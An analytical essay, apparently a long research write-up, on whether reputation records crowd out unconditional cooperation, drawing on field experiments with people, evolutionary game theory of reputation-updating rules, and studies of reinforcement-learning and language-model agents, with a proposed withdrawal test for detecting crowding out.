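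Lancker, Iyer and colleagues designed an experiment to separate lost goodwill from ordinary self-interest (*Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, 2025). They analysed the choices of 2,058 people in rural Senegal who each divided money between themselves and their village's mosque, clinic or school. In one game, participants had 1,200 francs, about half a day's farm wage, and no incentive to donate. In the other, they had 1,000 francs and earned a bonus of 200 if they donated at least 200.

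Someone who donates 500 francs and keeps 700 without the incentive can do the same in the game with the bonus. Giving more than 200 earns nothing extra, so the bonus provides no financial reason to change the donation. Yet people who had donated between 200 and 1,000 francs without the incentive gave on average 56 francs less with it, a drop of about 13 per cent.

People who played first without the incentive and then with it gave about 88 francs less in the second game, while people who started with the incentive showed no such drop. Some of this reflects a general tendency to give less in any second game. After allowing for that tendency, Lancker and colleagues still estimated that the incentive reduced giving by 36 francs. A coin toss was meant to decide the order of the games, but interviewers recorded the game without the incentive as coming first for 69 per cent of participants, and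 some interviewers had probably not tossed the coin. The result held among the five interviewers with the most even split between the two orders.

Lancker and colleagues also report that the most generous people cut their donations the most, as expected from the formula with G. This evidence is less convincing than the average drop. People who give unusually large amounts in one game tend to give less in another, whatever the incentive, because the large donation was partly due to chance. Lancker and colleagues reply that this tendency would not depend on the order of the games. This is a good defence of the average drop, which did depend on the order. But the extra drop among generous people was about the same in either order, as it would be if it were due to chance.

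The average donation can fall without anyone becoming less generous. In March 2022, the Ukrainian government promised a digital token to people who donated cryptocurrency. Tan and Tan (2022), in *Crypto Rewards in Fundraising*, found that donations in Ether, the currency more likely to qualify, rose from about 106 an hour to about 1,400, while their average size fell. Some new donors apparently gave tiny amounts just to get the token, and the government cancelled the plan within about a day. Tan and Tan interpret the smaller average as crowding out, but tiny donations from reward-seekers would lower the average even if every earlier donor gave as much as before. The Senegalese experiment avoids this problem because it compares each person with themselves.

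### Why the results conflict

Crowding out is common in experiments but far from universal. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments involving more than 26,000 people from 36 countries, and about three in ten of the experiments showed crowding in. Nearly all of them used games about sharing or social dilemmas, where people have plenty of goodwill to lose, so we can't infer from them how common crowding out is in the economy at large. Results from field experiments are even more mixed. Lancker and colleagues list several in which private incentives had no clear effect on people's motivation, and one that showed crowding in.

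Graf and colleagues propose that the differences come from social norms. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person always loses some esteem by appearing to have done a good deed for a reward. Graf and colleagues replace this fixed loss with a number between −1 and 1 that represents how acceptable people find the reward. If people consider a day off a proper way to thank blood donors, taking one doesn't harm a donor's reputation and may improve it, but the same donor loses esteem by accepting cash where people disapprove of paying for blood.

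They tested this with a survey of 26,192 people in 28 European countries, 38 per cent of whom had given blood at least once. In countries that gave donors time off work, people were more likely to have donated if the public approved of such rewards. For money, public approval did not significantly change the relationship between payment and donation, although people were more likely to have donated in countries where the public viewed payment more favourably. The survey also cannot establish causation. A country may introduce rewards because it is short of donors, and some respondents may have last given blood before the rewards existed.

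Even so, the idea explains why a fine encouraged restraint among Colombian villagers but had the opposite effect on parents in Haifa, which a simple theory of lost goodwill does not. The villagers apparently took the fine as a reminder of a duty, while the parents may have taken theirs as a price. If this is right, predicting how people will respond to a record requires knowing what they think it is for.

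### Being seen and playing again

Unlike a payment or a fine, a record does not itself give people anything or take anything away. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a longer or more public record makes people's actions more visible. This normally encourages good deeds, because more people will hear of them. But some people care more about their image than others do, and the more visible good deeds are, the more onlookers suspect that image was the motive. When visibility is already high, the total incentive from reputation grows only with the cube root of visibility, so making good deeds eight times as visible only doubles it. Greater visibility still does not weaken the incentive, and it does not change how much people care about others.

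There is good evidence that being seen affects whether people cooperate. When Switzerland introduced postal voting, voting became easier, but neighbours could no longer see who had gone to the polls. Overall turnout did not rise, and in small communities it fell. In laboratory games where one person divides money with another, people gave much less when even the experimenter could not find out how much they gave. Some help that looks unconditional may therefore depend on an audience. But these results do not show that the audience had weakened any earlier motive, because people may always have voted partly to be seen by their neighbours.

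An incentive may affect how much people help only while it lasts, or it may change what they learn to value. To find out which, researchers have to remove the incentive and watch what people do next. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, who both live in Italy, illustrate the difference with their own liking for pasta. If they keep eating it after they go home, their tastes have changed, but if they go back to potatoes, Italy had only affected what they chose there.

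In a model by Hwang and Bowles, the second kind of change can come about because people tend to adopt whatever behaviour seems common, and an incentive makes generous people harder to recognise. Suppose that 60 per cent of a population is public-spirited, but an incentive leads onlookers to attribute a fifth of their good deeds to the money. Only 48 per cent of the population then appears public-spirited. The tendency to copy the majority now works against generosity, although nobody has yet become less generous. The incentive also makes generosity cheaper, so the share of public-spirited people can still rise, but by less than a planner would expect. A public record could have a similar effect if people came to believe that others help only for the sake of their scores.

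The payment and fine experiments had different results after the incentive ended. In Haifa, lateness stayed high after the fine was removed. In Senegal, people who had already played with the bonus did not give noticeably less once it was gone. Both incentives were money. Researchers studying what people carry over from repeated games have found something closer to crowding in.

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Some played games in which another round was likely, so cooperation could benefit them, while others played games in which another round was unlikely and defection was the better choice. Everyone then played one-off games with strangers, in which past conduct could neither help nor hurt them. People from the longer games gave more, trusted more, and were more willing to punish selfishness. They seem to have formed a habit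 of cooperating when it could benefit them and carried it into the one-off games, much like the player in the envelope game who has learned to cooperate without looking in the envelope.

This result is some evidence against the view that cooperation under an incentive leaves people with nothing but calculation. It is weaker evidence about the effect of records themselves, because players in both groups could remember what their partner had done, and the groups differed in how much that memory could affect their future earnings. The comparison also doesn't show whether the long games made people more generous or the short ones made them less so. If the short games made them less generous, the result would suggest that people lose the habit of helping where helping does not pay.

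Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2017), in *From good institutions to generous citizens*, varied how effectively a central institution punished low contributions in a repeated public goods game, rather than how long the relationship lasted. Participants then decided how much money to share with a stranger, with no institution to punish them. Those who had played under the effective institution shared more, but they were not significantly more willing to pay to punish someone else's selfishness, so the study reproduced only part of Peysakhovich and Rand's result. The penalties were monetary, like the fines in Haifa. Parents were late more often under the Haifa fine, whereas effective penalties in this game led most people to cooperate, and they remained more generous after the penalties ended.

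## What crowding out would mean in a trained agent

The people in these experiments were willing to help before anyone offered them a bonus or threatened them with a fine. A trained agent may have no such willingness. Anyone who argues that records crowd out its unconditional cooperation therefore has to show that there was some to begin with. The full argument has four premises:

1. Records make conditional help possible and profitable.
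2. Training or competition then favours agents that help conditionally.
3. The agent would have helped regardless of any record.
4. The record overrides or removes that willingness, instead of only adding a second reason to help.

### From profit to displacement

If conditional help earns more reward and training favours whatever earns more reward, two conclusions follow. The selection claim is that where records exist, learning or competition replaces unconditional helpers with conditional ones. The conditioning claim is that where records exist, an individual agent changes so that its help depends on them. The selection claim can be true even if no agent ever changes its behaviour, as in a marketplace where unconditional helpers go out of business and strict reciprocators take their customers.

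Neither conclusion depends on what the agent would have done without a record. For example, an agent that refused everyone at the start of training and then learned to help partners with good scores fits the conditioning claim, even though training only made it more helpful.

The displacement claim is that the record makes an agent help less in some cases than it would have if no record had ever existed. This claim depends on the other two premises. An agent can't lose a willingness to help that it never had, and an agent that is willing may remain so after gaining a new incentive.

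Suppose an agent's reward is its own payoff plus k times its partner's, in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Without a record, helping a stranger is worth 3k − 1. Now suppose a record raises the agent's later rewards by 2 when it helps a good partner and lowers them by 1 when it helps a bad one. The table shows what helping is worth at two values of k.

| | No record | Record, good partner | Record, bad partner |
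|---|---|---|---|
| **k = 0.5** | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| **k = 0.2** | −0.4 | 1.6 | −1.4 |

An agent with k = 0.5 helps everyone until the record is introduced, and then refuses bad partners. The record displaces unconditional cooperation, but only while it lasts. The weight the agent gives its partner's payoff, k, hasn't changed, so the agent will help everyone again once the record is gone and it has adjusted. If k falls to 0.2 while the record is in place, the agent still helps good partners and refuses bad ones, so the drop doesn't show in its behavior until the record disappears and it refuses everyone.

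### What could stand in for the human mechanisms

Some agents have a term like k in their reward. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained groups of five agents on games such as Cleanup, in which apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Clearing waste earns nothing. Each agent's reward was its own score plus an extra amount, which a small neural network calculated from how well all five agents were doing. Ordinary learning adjusted the agents' behaviour, while a slower process of simulated evolution adjusted the network.

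A record could do lasting damage to agents' concern for others in a system like this. If reputations already made agents clear the waste, groups with a weaker concern for others would score just as well, and selection would not preserve that concern. Wang and colleagues did not test this prediction. If the designers fix the extra term by hand, the record can still outweigh it but won't reduce it.

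A fine can convey distrust to people, but this effect is harder to reproduce in a trained agent. A reinforcement-learning agent trained from scratch treats a score only as a number that may predict reward. A language model has learned from many texts in which people monitor those they distrust, so telling it about a reputation system might lead it to expect worse partners. Some people also resent being controlled. Agents have no obvious counterpart to this resentment, though a language model might imitate it.

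A changed norm has a more plausible stand-in, a cue in the prompt that makes the setting look like trade. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave language models stories about high-stakes dilemmas, with and without numerical payoffs. In stories built on the prisoner's dilemma and a related game, adding the payoffs lowered the share of choices that were best for both sides by an average of 10.6 percentage points across 14 models. Several models barely changed, and in one the share rose. A score beside a request for help also adds a number, and might have a similar effect.

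Merely mentioning an incentive may not be enough, however. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), telling models that someone would grade them had no effect in four tasks, unlike incentives built into the payoffs. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found that promising a model $1,000 for a task made it more likely to choose that task but had mixed effects on its effort. They ran each condition in a separate session, so they did not test what happens when a promise is withdrawn.

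Lastly, training can tie a habit to the circumstances in which the agent learned it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. In one version, every example began with an instruction to always speak Spanish. When the researchers dropped the instruction after training, the model answered in English, though often still in capitals. They suggest that the instruction already explained the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. If a record of obligations similarly explains every act of help during training, an agent may learn to help only where there is a record.

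But the analogy is imperfect, because the model did not answer in Spanish by default before this training. The instruction therefore kept it from acquiring a general habit rather than removing an existing one. Tan and colleagues also trained the model on examples, not with rewards.

### Can an agent with one reward lose a motive?

Crowding out seems to require at least two motives, one of which drives out the other, but a reinforcement-learning agent has a single objective, total reward. In Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's formula, too, goodwill can't be crowded out in someone who had none to begin with.

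The objection succeeds against agents trained from scratch on their own payoffs. Such learners typically end up defecting in social dilemmas, as Wang and colleagues note, so any help that a record produces is a gain. The objection is less convincing when an agent already has a habit of helping. An agent that learned to help where helping was rewarded may keep helping for a while where it isn't, even though nothing in its reward refers to kindness. The displacement claim is about what an agent does, so a habit of helping is enough for the claim to apply.

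Besides a habit, a language model may have many characters to draw on. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate these characters during its initial training, because predicting text requires working out what all sorts of people would do next, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, the same network could behave differently when a prompt describes a neighbour in trouble than when it describes a counterparty with a credit score. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes similarly describe people as having a range of motives, from spiteful to generous, with the situation determining which of them matters.

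This answers the objection, but it supports only temporary displacement. If context selects a disposition, restoring the old context should bring the old disposition back. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains.

### A withdrawal test

A test for crowding out begins with a baseline in which agents meet partners and no record of obligations exists. The experimenter then introduces a record for a randomly chosen half of the agents and later removes it. The other half never has one. Partners should follow a script throughout, because a record may also change how unscripted partners behave, and agents may respond to that change.

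While the record is on, the experimenter separately measures how much the agent helps partners with good, bad and blank records. Blank records are measured separately because agents do not always rank them between good and bad. Tewolde and colleagues found that language models cooperated more with agents that had no history yet than with agents that had cooperated in the last round.

Here is an invented result for the agents that had a record:

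| Partner's record | Share of partners | Help at baseline | Help with the record | Help after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | 80% | 40% | 90% | 25% |
| **Bad** | 10% | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| **Blank** | 10% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| **All partners** | 100% | 40% | 76% | 25% |

The overall rate of helping almost doubles with the record, from 40 to 76 per cent. Out of 100 partners, the agents help 72 with good records instead of 32, one with a bad record instead of four, and three with blank records instead of four. The gain of 40 outweighs the loss of four because most partners have good records. If the remaining partners were always half bad and half blank, the overall rate would fall below its baseline only if fewer than about 29 per cent of partners had good records.

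If the record had only added a reason to help good partners, the agents would still have helped 40 per cent of the others, and the overall rate would have been 80 per cent. The four-point shortfall from that rate is the crowding out. It is unsurprising that bad partners received less help, since a record creates an incentive largely through the threat of refusal. The drop in help for blank partners is more telling, because they had done nothing to deserve less.

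The average helping rate with the record also doesn't predict the rate after the record is withdrawn. After withdrawal, the agents again face partners they know nothing about, and they help 25 per cent of them, down from 40 per cent at the start. The record accounts for the whole 15-point drop if the control group still helps 40 per cent, and for none of it if the control group has also fallen to 25. With one decision per independent run, an experimenter would need about 150 runs in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 25 and 40 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level.

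For reinforcement-learning agents that keep learning, a control group that never had a record matters even more than the baseline. An agent that starts with a habit of helping strangers will gradually lose it even without a record, so only comparison with the control group can show whether a record speeds up that loss or helps preserve the habit. Removing the record also means replacing the score with some other value, and an agent may treat a zero as a terrible reputation.

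If a language-model agent's conversation continues, the old scores may remain in the text and affect its choices. If the experimenter starts a new conversation with the baseline prompt and an empty memory, an agent whose network has not changed will behave as it did at baseline. Any loss of unconditional cooperation that remains under these conditions must come from further training.

Even then, the disposition may only be hidden. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), behaviour that training had suppressed came back more strongly under prompts that put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. An experimenter who finds a drop to 25 per cent should therefore try several other prompts before concluding that the agent has lost its willingness to help.

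### Other causes of the same drop

Adding a record changes the prompt, and language models can react to prompt changes that have nothing to do with reputation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the same description of a strategic player in different layouts, such as a paragraph and a table. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, layout alone changed gpt-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by one point. A 15-point drop in cooperation after the record is withdrawn is therefore weak evidence of crowding out unless it appears under several wordings and layouts.

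Agents trained with a record can also change their behaviour simply because familiar text is missing. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that removing a sentence that had appeared in every training example sometimes weakened what a model had learned, even when the sentence was irrelevant. A fair control group would train with irrelevant text in place of the record and lose that text when the other agents lose the record. Developers might reduce the problem by leaving the record out of some training episodes. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, preserved more of the behaviour they wanted by pairing a small set of examples with varied prompts instead of the usual one.

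A record also makes the context longer, and a long history may change an agent's choices whatever it contains. Comparing the record with filler of the same length, such as a log of past weather, would separate the effect of length from the effect of reputation.

Cooperation often declines over time, so it may be lower after withdrawal than at baseline even if withdrawal has no effect. It declined over ten rounds of a public goods game in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), and *SODE* (2026) cites earlier evidence that cooperation often collapses as a known last round approaches. The control group should therefore play the same number of rounds, and neither group should know which round is the last.

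Finally, many prompts give the agent a goal. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes a prisoner's dilemma prompt in neutral language and a moralised one, in which the alternative to cooperating fairly is to "exploit the other person for personal gain". Both tell the model that its goal is to maximise its total points. An agent that follows this instruction will refuse to cooperate with strangers at baseline, so there will be no unconditional cooperation for the record to crowd out. If the instruction is introduced at the same time as the record, the experimenter may attribute to the record a drop in cooperation that the instruction caused. A safer prompt gives the payoffs, sets no goal, and keeps the same wording throughout the experiment.

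## Whether accurate records select against unconditional cooperators

The selection claim is about which strategies earn more where records exist, so arithmetic can test much of it before anyone trains an agent. In a simple model, a large population plays the donation game in pairs, and everyone is donor and recipient equally often. Each player has either a good or a bad standing, which everyone agrees on. Unconditional helpers always help, defectors never help, and discriminators help only partners in good standing. Players tend to copy whoever earns more, so higher-earning strategies spread.

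### What each strategy earns

Let a, n and d be the population shares of unconditional helpers, defectors and discriminators. Let A, N and D be the proportion of each type in good standing, and s the proportion of the whole population. A player always receives b from an unconditional helper, and receives b from a discriminator only when in good standing. Unconditional helpers pay c every time they are asked. Discriminators pay it only when the partner is in good standing, which happens with probability s. The average payoffs are therefore

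- unconditional helper: b(a + dA) − c
- defector: b(a + dN)
- discriminator: b(a + dD) − cs

Suppose the records contain no errors, there are no defectors, and everyone starts in good standing. Discriminators never meet anyone they would refuse to help, so A, D and s all equal 1. Discriminators and unconditional helpers therefore behave identically, and both earn b − c. There is no selection against unconditional helpers, and their share drifts up or down by chance as players copy one another.

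Drift can let a defector invade. Discriminators soon refuse to help the defector, so it earns only ba, from unconditional helpers, while everyone else earns about b − c. The defector does better if a is larger than 1 − c/b, which is one half when b = 2 and c = 1. *The evolution of cooperation and diversity by integrated indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a standard problem for theories of conditional cooperation. When everyone cooperates, the two kinds of helper behave the same way, so unconditional helpers spread by chance and defectors then invade. Most models avoid the problem by assuming that players make mistakes, which put some of them in bad standing and give discriminators someone to refuse.

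Once some players are in bad standing, the two kinds of helper no longer earn the same. Subtracting one payoff from the other gives the discriminator's lead over the unconditional helper:

c(1 − s) − bd(A − D).

The first term is what a discriminator saves by refusing to help partners in bad standing. The second is the help it loses if those refusals damage its own standing. Whether they do depends on how onlookers judge a refusal.

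### Four rules for updating a reputation

The four best-studied updating rules all count helping a partner in good standing as good and refusing to help one as bad. They differ in how they treat someone who meets a partner in bad standing.

| Updating rule | Standing after helping a partner in bad standing | Standing after refusing one |
|---|---|---|
| **Scoring** | Good | Bad |
| **Simple standing** | Good | Good |
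| **Shunning** | Bad | Bad |
| **Stern judging** | Bad | Good |

Two equally accurate records of the same acts can reward opposite behaviour if they use different rules to assign reputations. An unconditional cooperator who helps a defector keeps a good reputation under scoring and simple standing, but loses it under shunning and stern judging. A discriminator who refuses to help the same defector loses its good reputation under scoring and shunning.

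Scoring is the simplest rule, because an onlooker needs to see only what the donor did. But it penalises the refusals that keep defectors in check. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* calls this the rule's Achilles heel. Without errors, unconditional helpers are always in good standing under scoring and defectors never are. A discriminator is in good standing if its last partner was, so D = s. The discriminator's lead over the unconditional helper is then

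(1 − s)(c − bd),

and its lead over the defector is s(bd − c). Both change sign when d = c/b. If b = 2 and c = 1 and discriminators make up more than half the population, unconditional helpers earn the most and defectors the least. If they make up less than half, the order is reversed.

Discriminators deter defection by refusing to help defectors, but these refusals damage their own reputations. Unconditional helpers are second-order free riders because they benefit from the deterrence without damaging their reputations. They become more common until too few discriminators are left to deter defection.

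The label fits less well under simple standing and stern judging, where a discriminator loses nothing by a justified refusal and saves c. Unconditional helpers still rely on others to deter defectors, but they give up more than discriminators do. They can do better than discriminators only if discriminating has some other disadvantage, such as the effort of looking up a record.

### When unconditional helpers can invade

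In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022) work out when a few unconditional helpers can spread among discriminators. In their model, a player who means to help may fail to, and onlookers may record the wrong standing. Each kind of mistake has probability 0.02 in their main example.

When nearly everyone is a discriminator, d is close to 1 and D equals s, so unconditional helpers do better if

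b(A − s) > c(1 − s).

The left side is the extra help they receive for a better reputation, and the right side is the extra help they give. To find A, consider someone who means to help a partner in good standing. That person ends up in good standing if both steps go right or both go wrong, with probability 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9608. Under scoring the same holds when the partner is in bad standing, so A = 0.9608. With b = 2 and c = 1, the condition becomes

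2(0.9608 − s) > 1 − s,

which requires s to be below about 0.92. Under simple standing, a player who means to help a partner in bad standing gets a good name with probability 0.98, because even an accidental refusal counts as good. This barely changes the cutoff, which is still about 0.92. Under shunning and stern judging, helping such a partner usually ruins the helper's name. The condition would then require s to be above 1, which is impossible, so unconditional helpers cannot invade.

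Unconditional helpers can invade when fewer than 92 per cent of discriminators are in good standing. This cutoff is the same under scoring and simple standing, but discriminators judge one another differently under the two rules, so the share in good standing differs. That share settles when as many discriminators gain a good name each round as lose one. Under scoring, a player who fails to help by chance gets a bad name, and the next discriminator refuses to help that player and gets a bad name too. Bad names spread this way until only 34 per cent are in good standing, which lets unconditional helpers invade. Under simple standing, 96 per cent are in good standing, which is enough to keep unconditional helpers out.

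The payoffs below follow from the same model. They include the 2 per cent of intended help that fails.

| Updating rule | Discriminators in good standing | Unconditional helpers in good standing | Discriminator's payoff | Unconditional helper's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scoring** | 34% | 96% | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| **Simple standing** | 96% | 96% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| **Shunning** | 34% | 34% | 0.33 | −0.32 |
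| **Stern judging** | 96% | 93% | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The invasion condition simplifies to b(Q − R) > c, where Q is the chance of good standing after trying to help a partner in bad standing, and R is the chance after refusing one. Unconditional helpers can therefore invade when helping a disreputable partner improves their own reputation enough to outweigh the cost. Q − R is about 0.94 under scoring, zero under simple standing and shunning, and −0.94 under stern judging. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) derives the same condition as a special case of a model in which refusing can also be costly. When refusing costs more than helping, unconditional helpers are the ones who can resist invasion.

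Under scoring, the success of unconditional cooperators does not last. Once discriminators fall below about 53 per cent of the population, defectors earn more than both discriminators and unconditional cooperators. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts that later theorists found scoring could not keep cooperation stable once players made mistakes, and this threshold is one way to explain why.

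### More accurate records, weaker selection

Under simple standing, discriminators earn only 0.04 more per round than unconditional helpers, entirely by refusing the 4 per cent of partners in bad standing. If both error rates fall from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, only about 0.4 per cent of partners are in bad standing, and the lead shrinks to 0.004. Under stern judging, the same change cuts the lead from about 0.11 to 0.01. Once discriminators have driven out defectors, more accurate records therefore bring the population closer to drift. Records select strongly against unconditional helpers only if many partners are in bad standing, either because they defect or because the record is wrong about them.

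The effort of checking records could also erase this small lead. At the original error rates under simple standing, a discriminator would earn less than someone who helped without looking if each check reduced its payoff by more than about 4 per cent of the cost of helping. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* addresses this second kind of free riding and concludes that it can be overcome. In the opening example, reading another agent's score takes little effort compared with cleaning its data, but checking whether each of its past refusals was justified may not.

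Accuracy also helps conditional cooperation in another way. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of three, in which each player sees the standing of the other two before deciding whether to contribute. It looked for combinations of an updating rule and a cooperative strategy that no other strategy could invade, and found more of them when errors were rarer. Under the most robust strategies, players in good standing contributed when both of the others were also in good standing, but not when exactly one of them wasn't. A strategy passes this test if it earns even slightly more than its rivals, so better records can make conditional cooperation stable under more rules while reducing its lead over unconditional help.

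The rules for judging reputations may themselves compete. Kessinger and colleagues also let players move between two groups with different rules. Stern judging usually won even when its group started smaller, because its followers cooperated with one another and gave little unreturned help to the other group. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) had already found in *Stern-Judging* that the rule emerged in simulated evolution. If populations choose their rules this way, they may end up with one that treats helping a disreputable partner as an offence. When every player judged alone, however, simple standing did better than stern judging.

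### When observers judge privately

All these calculations assume that everyone agrees about everyone else's standing. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) calls this a strong idealisation, though a useful point of reference. When opinions differ, a discriminator that refuses to cooperate with someone it considers bad can lose its good standing with an onlooker who considers that person good.

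In the extreme case, each person's opinion is independent of everyone else's. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, give an example in which Alice decides whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Alice wants Charlie's good opinion, which depends on what Charlie thinks of Bob. Her own opinion of Bob doesn't help her predict Charlie's, so she has no reason to act on it. She should help everyone if a good reputation gains her more than she loses by helping, and no one if it gains her less. Murase and Hilbe prove that no conditional strategy is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent. At best, such a strategy earns the same as its rivals, which can then spread by drift.

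Shared information only partly restores the reason to discriminate. Suppose everybody sees every act and applies simple standing, but each person occasionally makes mistakes, independently of the others. Nearly everyone is then in good standing with nearly everyone else. If Alice thinks badly of Bob, the chance that Charlie thinks well of him is about one half, because her bad opinion is about as likely to come from her own mistake as from something Bob did. Refusing Bob saves Alice c, but about half the time she loses her good standing with Charlie, which is worth b. Refusing is better for her only if b is less than about 2c. At b = 3 and c = 1, she does better by helping everyone, including people she considers bad.

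Stern judging fails at any ratio of benefit to cost under these conditions, because one disagreement leads to others. It can become stable if players gossip, which in a model that Murase and Hilbe analyse means copying one another's opinions between rounds. With b = 2, c = 1 and a 2 per cent chance of misjudging an act, their formula implies that stern judging becomes stable once gossip has removed a little over a quarter of the disagreement that independent opinions would produce.

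Kessinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in populations divided into groups that share opinions internally but not with one another. With two groups, cooperation among stern-judging discriminators fell to about 71 per cent, and with more groups it eventually collapsed. Cooperation held up much better under simple standing. With five or more groups, unconditional helpers could invade the discriminators, and the two settled into a stable mixture.

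Private judgement can thus protect or even favour unconditional helpers, while a single public verdict on each agent's standing removes that protection. A public log of acts need not remove it, since agents could judge the same log by different rules.

### What a large society has to record

All the updating rules except scoring require information about partners' partners, those partners' partners, and so on, which makes complete records hard to keep. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) asked how much of this information a society needs to sustain cooperation. In their model, players from a very large population meet in random pairs, choose at the same time, and see only each other's records. They looked for strict equilibria, in which anyone who departs from the common strategy ends up worse off.

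If records show only a player's own acts, the donation game has just one strict equilibrium, and in it nobody ever helps. Helping lowers a player's payoff by the same amount and has the same effect on its record whoever the partner is. So a player who strictly prefers either helping or refusing with one partner must have the same preference with every partner. But if nobody's choice depends on the partner's record, a bad record does its owner no harm, and there is no reason to help anyone. This holds even if the record is complete and free of errors.

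Adding the partner's action in the same encounter to a player's record solves the problem. Players can then count it as an offence to refuse someone who helped, and ignore encounters in which both refused. Clark and colleagues prove that such records can sustain almost universal cooperation when players live long and errors are rare. Nobody needs to trace the partner's earlier partners, because a partner in good standing would have helped another player in good standing, so the partner's action shows whether the refusal was justified. Clark and colleagues cite eBay as a platform whose ratings lack this context and Airbnb as one that provides some of it.

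Players can also do without the extra information if they can leave an encounter. If leaving gives both sides less than mutual help would, nobody gains by leaving a partner who is about to help. Defection can then count against a player's record without leaving doing so, and players can punish defectors by leaving.

These results depend on the demanding requirement that equilibria be strict. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* notes that non-strict equilibria can sustain some cooperation, even in games where Clark and colleagues find no strict equilibrium with cooperation. But players in those equilibria have no positive reason to discriminate, which is also what lets unconditional helpers drift in.

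### Do unconditional helpers invite defectors?

Unconditional helpers can undermine cooperation by helping defectors, but only when they are common enough. With accurate records, a rare defector does better than a population of unconditional helpers and discriminators only if unconditional helpers make up more than 1 − c/b of it, where b is the benefit of receiving help and c is the cost of giving it. This threshold is two thirds when b = 3 and c = 1, and 99 per cent when b = 100 and c = 1. Drift can carry a population past the threshold, but it takes longer when the threshold is high.

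Defectors can also persist without unconditional helpers. A population of only defectors resists discriminators under all four updating rules in Kessinger and colleagues' model and under every rule in Wei and colleagues' model. Sasaki and colleagues study reciprocators who help anyone after receiving help, and otherwise help only partners in good standing. Under a suitable updating rule, these reciprocators keep unconditional helpers out even when nobody makes mistakes, because they give less help but have equally good standing. Yet they coexist permanently with defectors. At b = 3 and c = 1, half the population defects and players help only 37.5 per cent of the time. This mix is also vulnerable to players who help only after receiving help, whatever their partner's standing.

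Under private judgement, stable mixtures of discriminators and unconditional helpers keep defectors out, which is further evidence against the charge. Murase and Hilbe caution that theorists have tested these mixtures against only a few strategies. Nobody knows whether the mixtures would remain stable against a wider range of strategies, such as helping at random.

Clark and colleagues also show that some unconditional help can reduce defection. They call a player a supercooperator while its record makes it best to help every partner, including those who will refuse. In their construction, players become supercooperators when one more recorded refusal would make them permanent defectors. To avoid this, they help everyone, so their records deteriorate more slowly and fewer of them become defectors. The other players then meet fewer defectors and refuse less often, so their records stay better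 too. When the temptation to defect is large, the cooperative equilibria they consider cannot exist without supercooperators.

This result requires a game in which defecting gains a player much more against a defector than against a cooperator, so it does not apply to the donation game with records of a player's own acts, where the only strict equilibrium has no cooperation. Supercooperators ignore only their partner's record, not their own, and would stop helping if their acts were no longer recorded. Even in the games where they are essential, their share must stay below the limit at which a newcomer would do better by defecting for life. In the notation of the donation game, that limit is again 1 − c/b.

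## What reinforcement-learning agents learn from reputations

A strategy that earns the most in theory may still be hard to learn, because a reinforcement-learning agent has to find it by trial and error while its partners change their own behaviour. Researchers usually start with agents that know nothing and receive only their own payoffs. Without reputations, such agents usually learn to defect. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 400 agents on a square grid, each playing the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Agents that saw only their neighbours' previous moves stopped cooperating altogether, even when defecting against a cooperator earned just 1.1, compared with 1 for cooperating. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement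 Learning*, used a donation game in which helping lowered the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 0.5. Ten agents trained with PPO, a standard method that improves a policy in small steps, also settled on defection.

These agents almost never cooperate unconditionally, so their behaviour is evidence about the conditioning claim, not about whether records crowd out unconditional cooperation.

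### Reputation as an input

The simplest change is to show the agent its partner's reputation before it decides. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, did this with Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table estimating the payoff of each action in each situation. They split 50 agents into a majority of 45 and a minority of five. Each agent saw whether its partner's reputation was good or bad and whether the partner belonged to its own group, so its table had eight entries, two actions for each of four kinds of partner. It usually took the action with the higher estimate and occasionally experimented.

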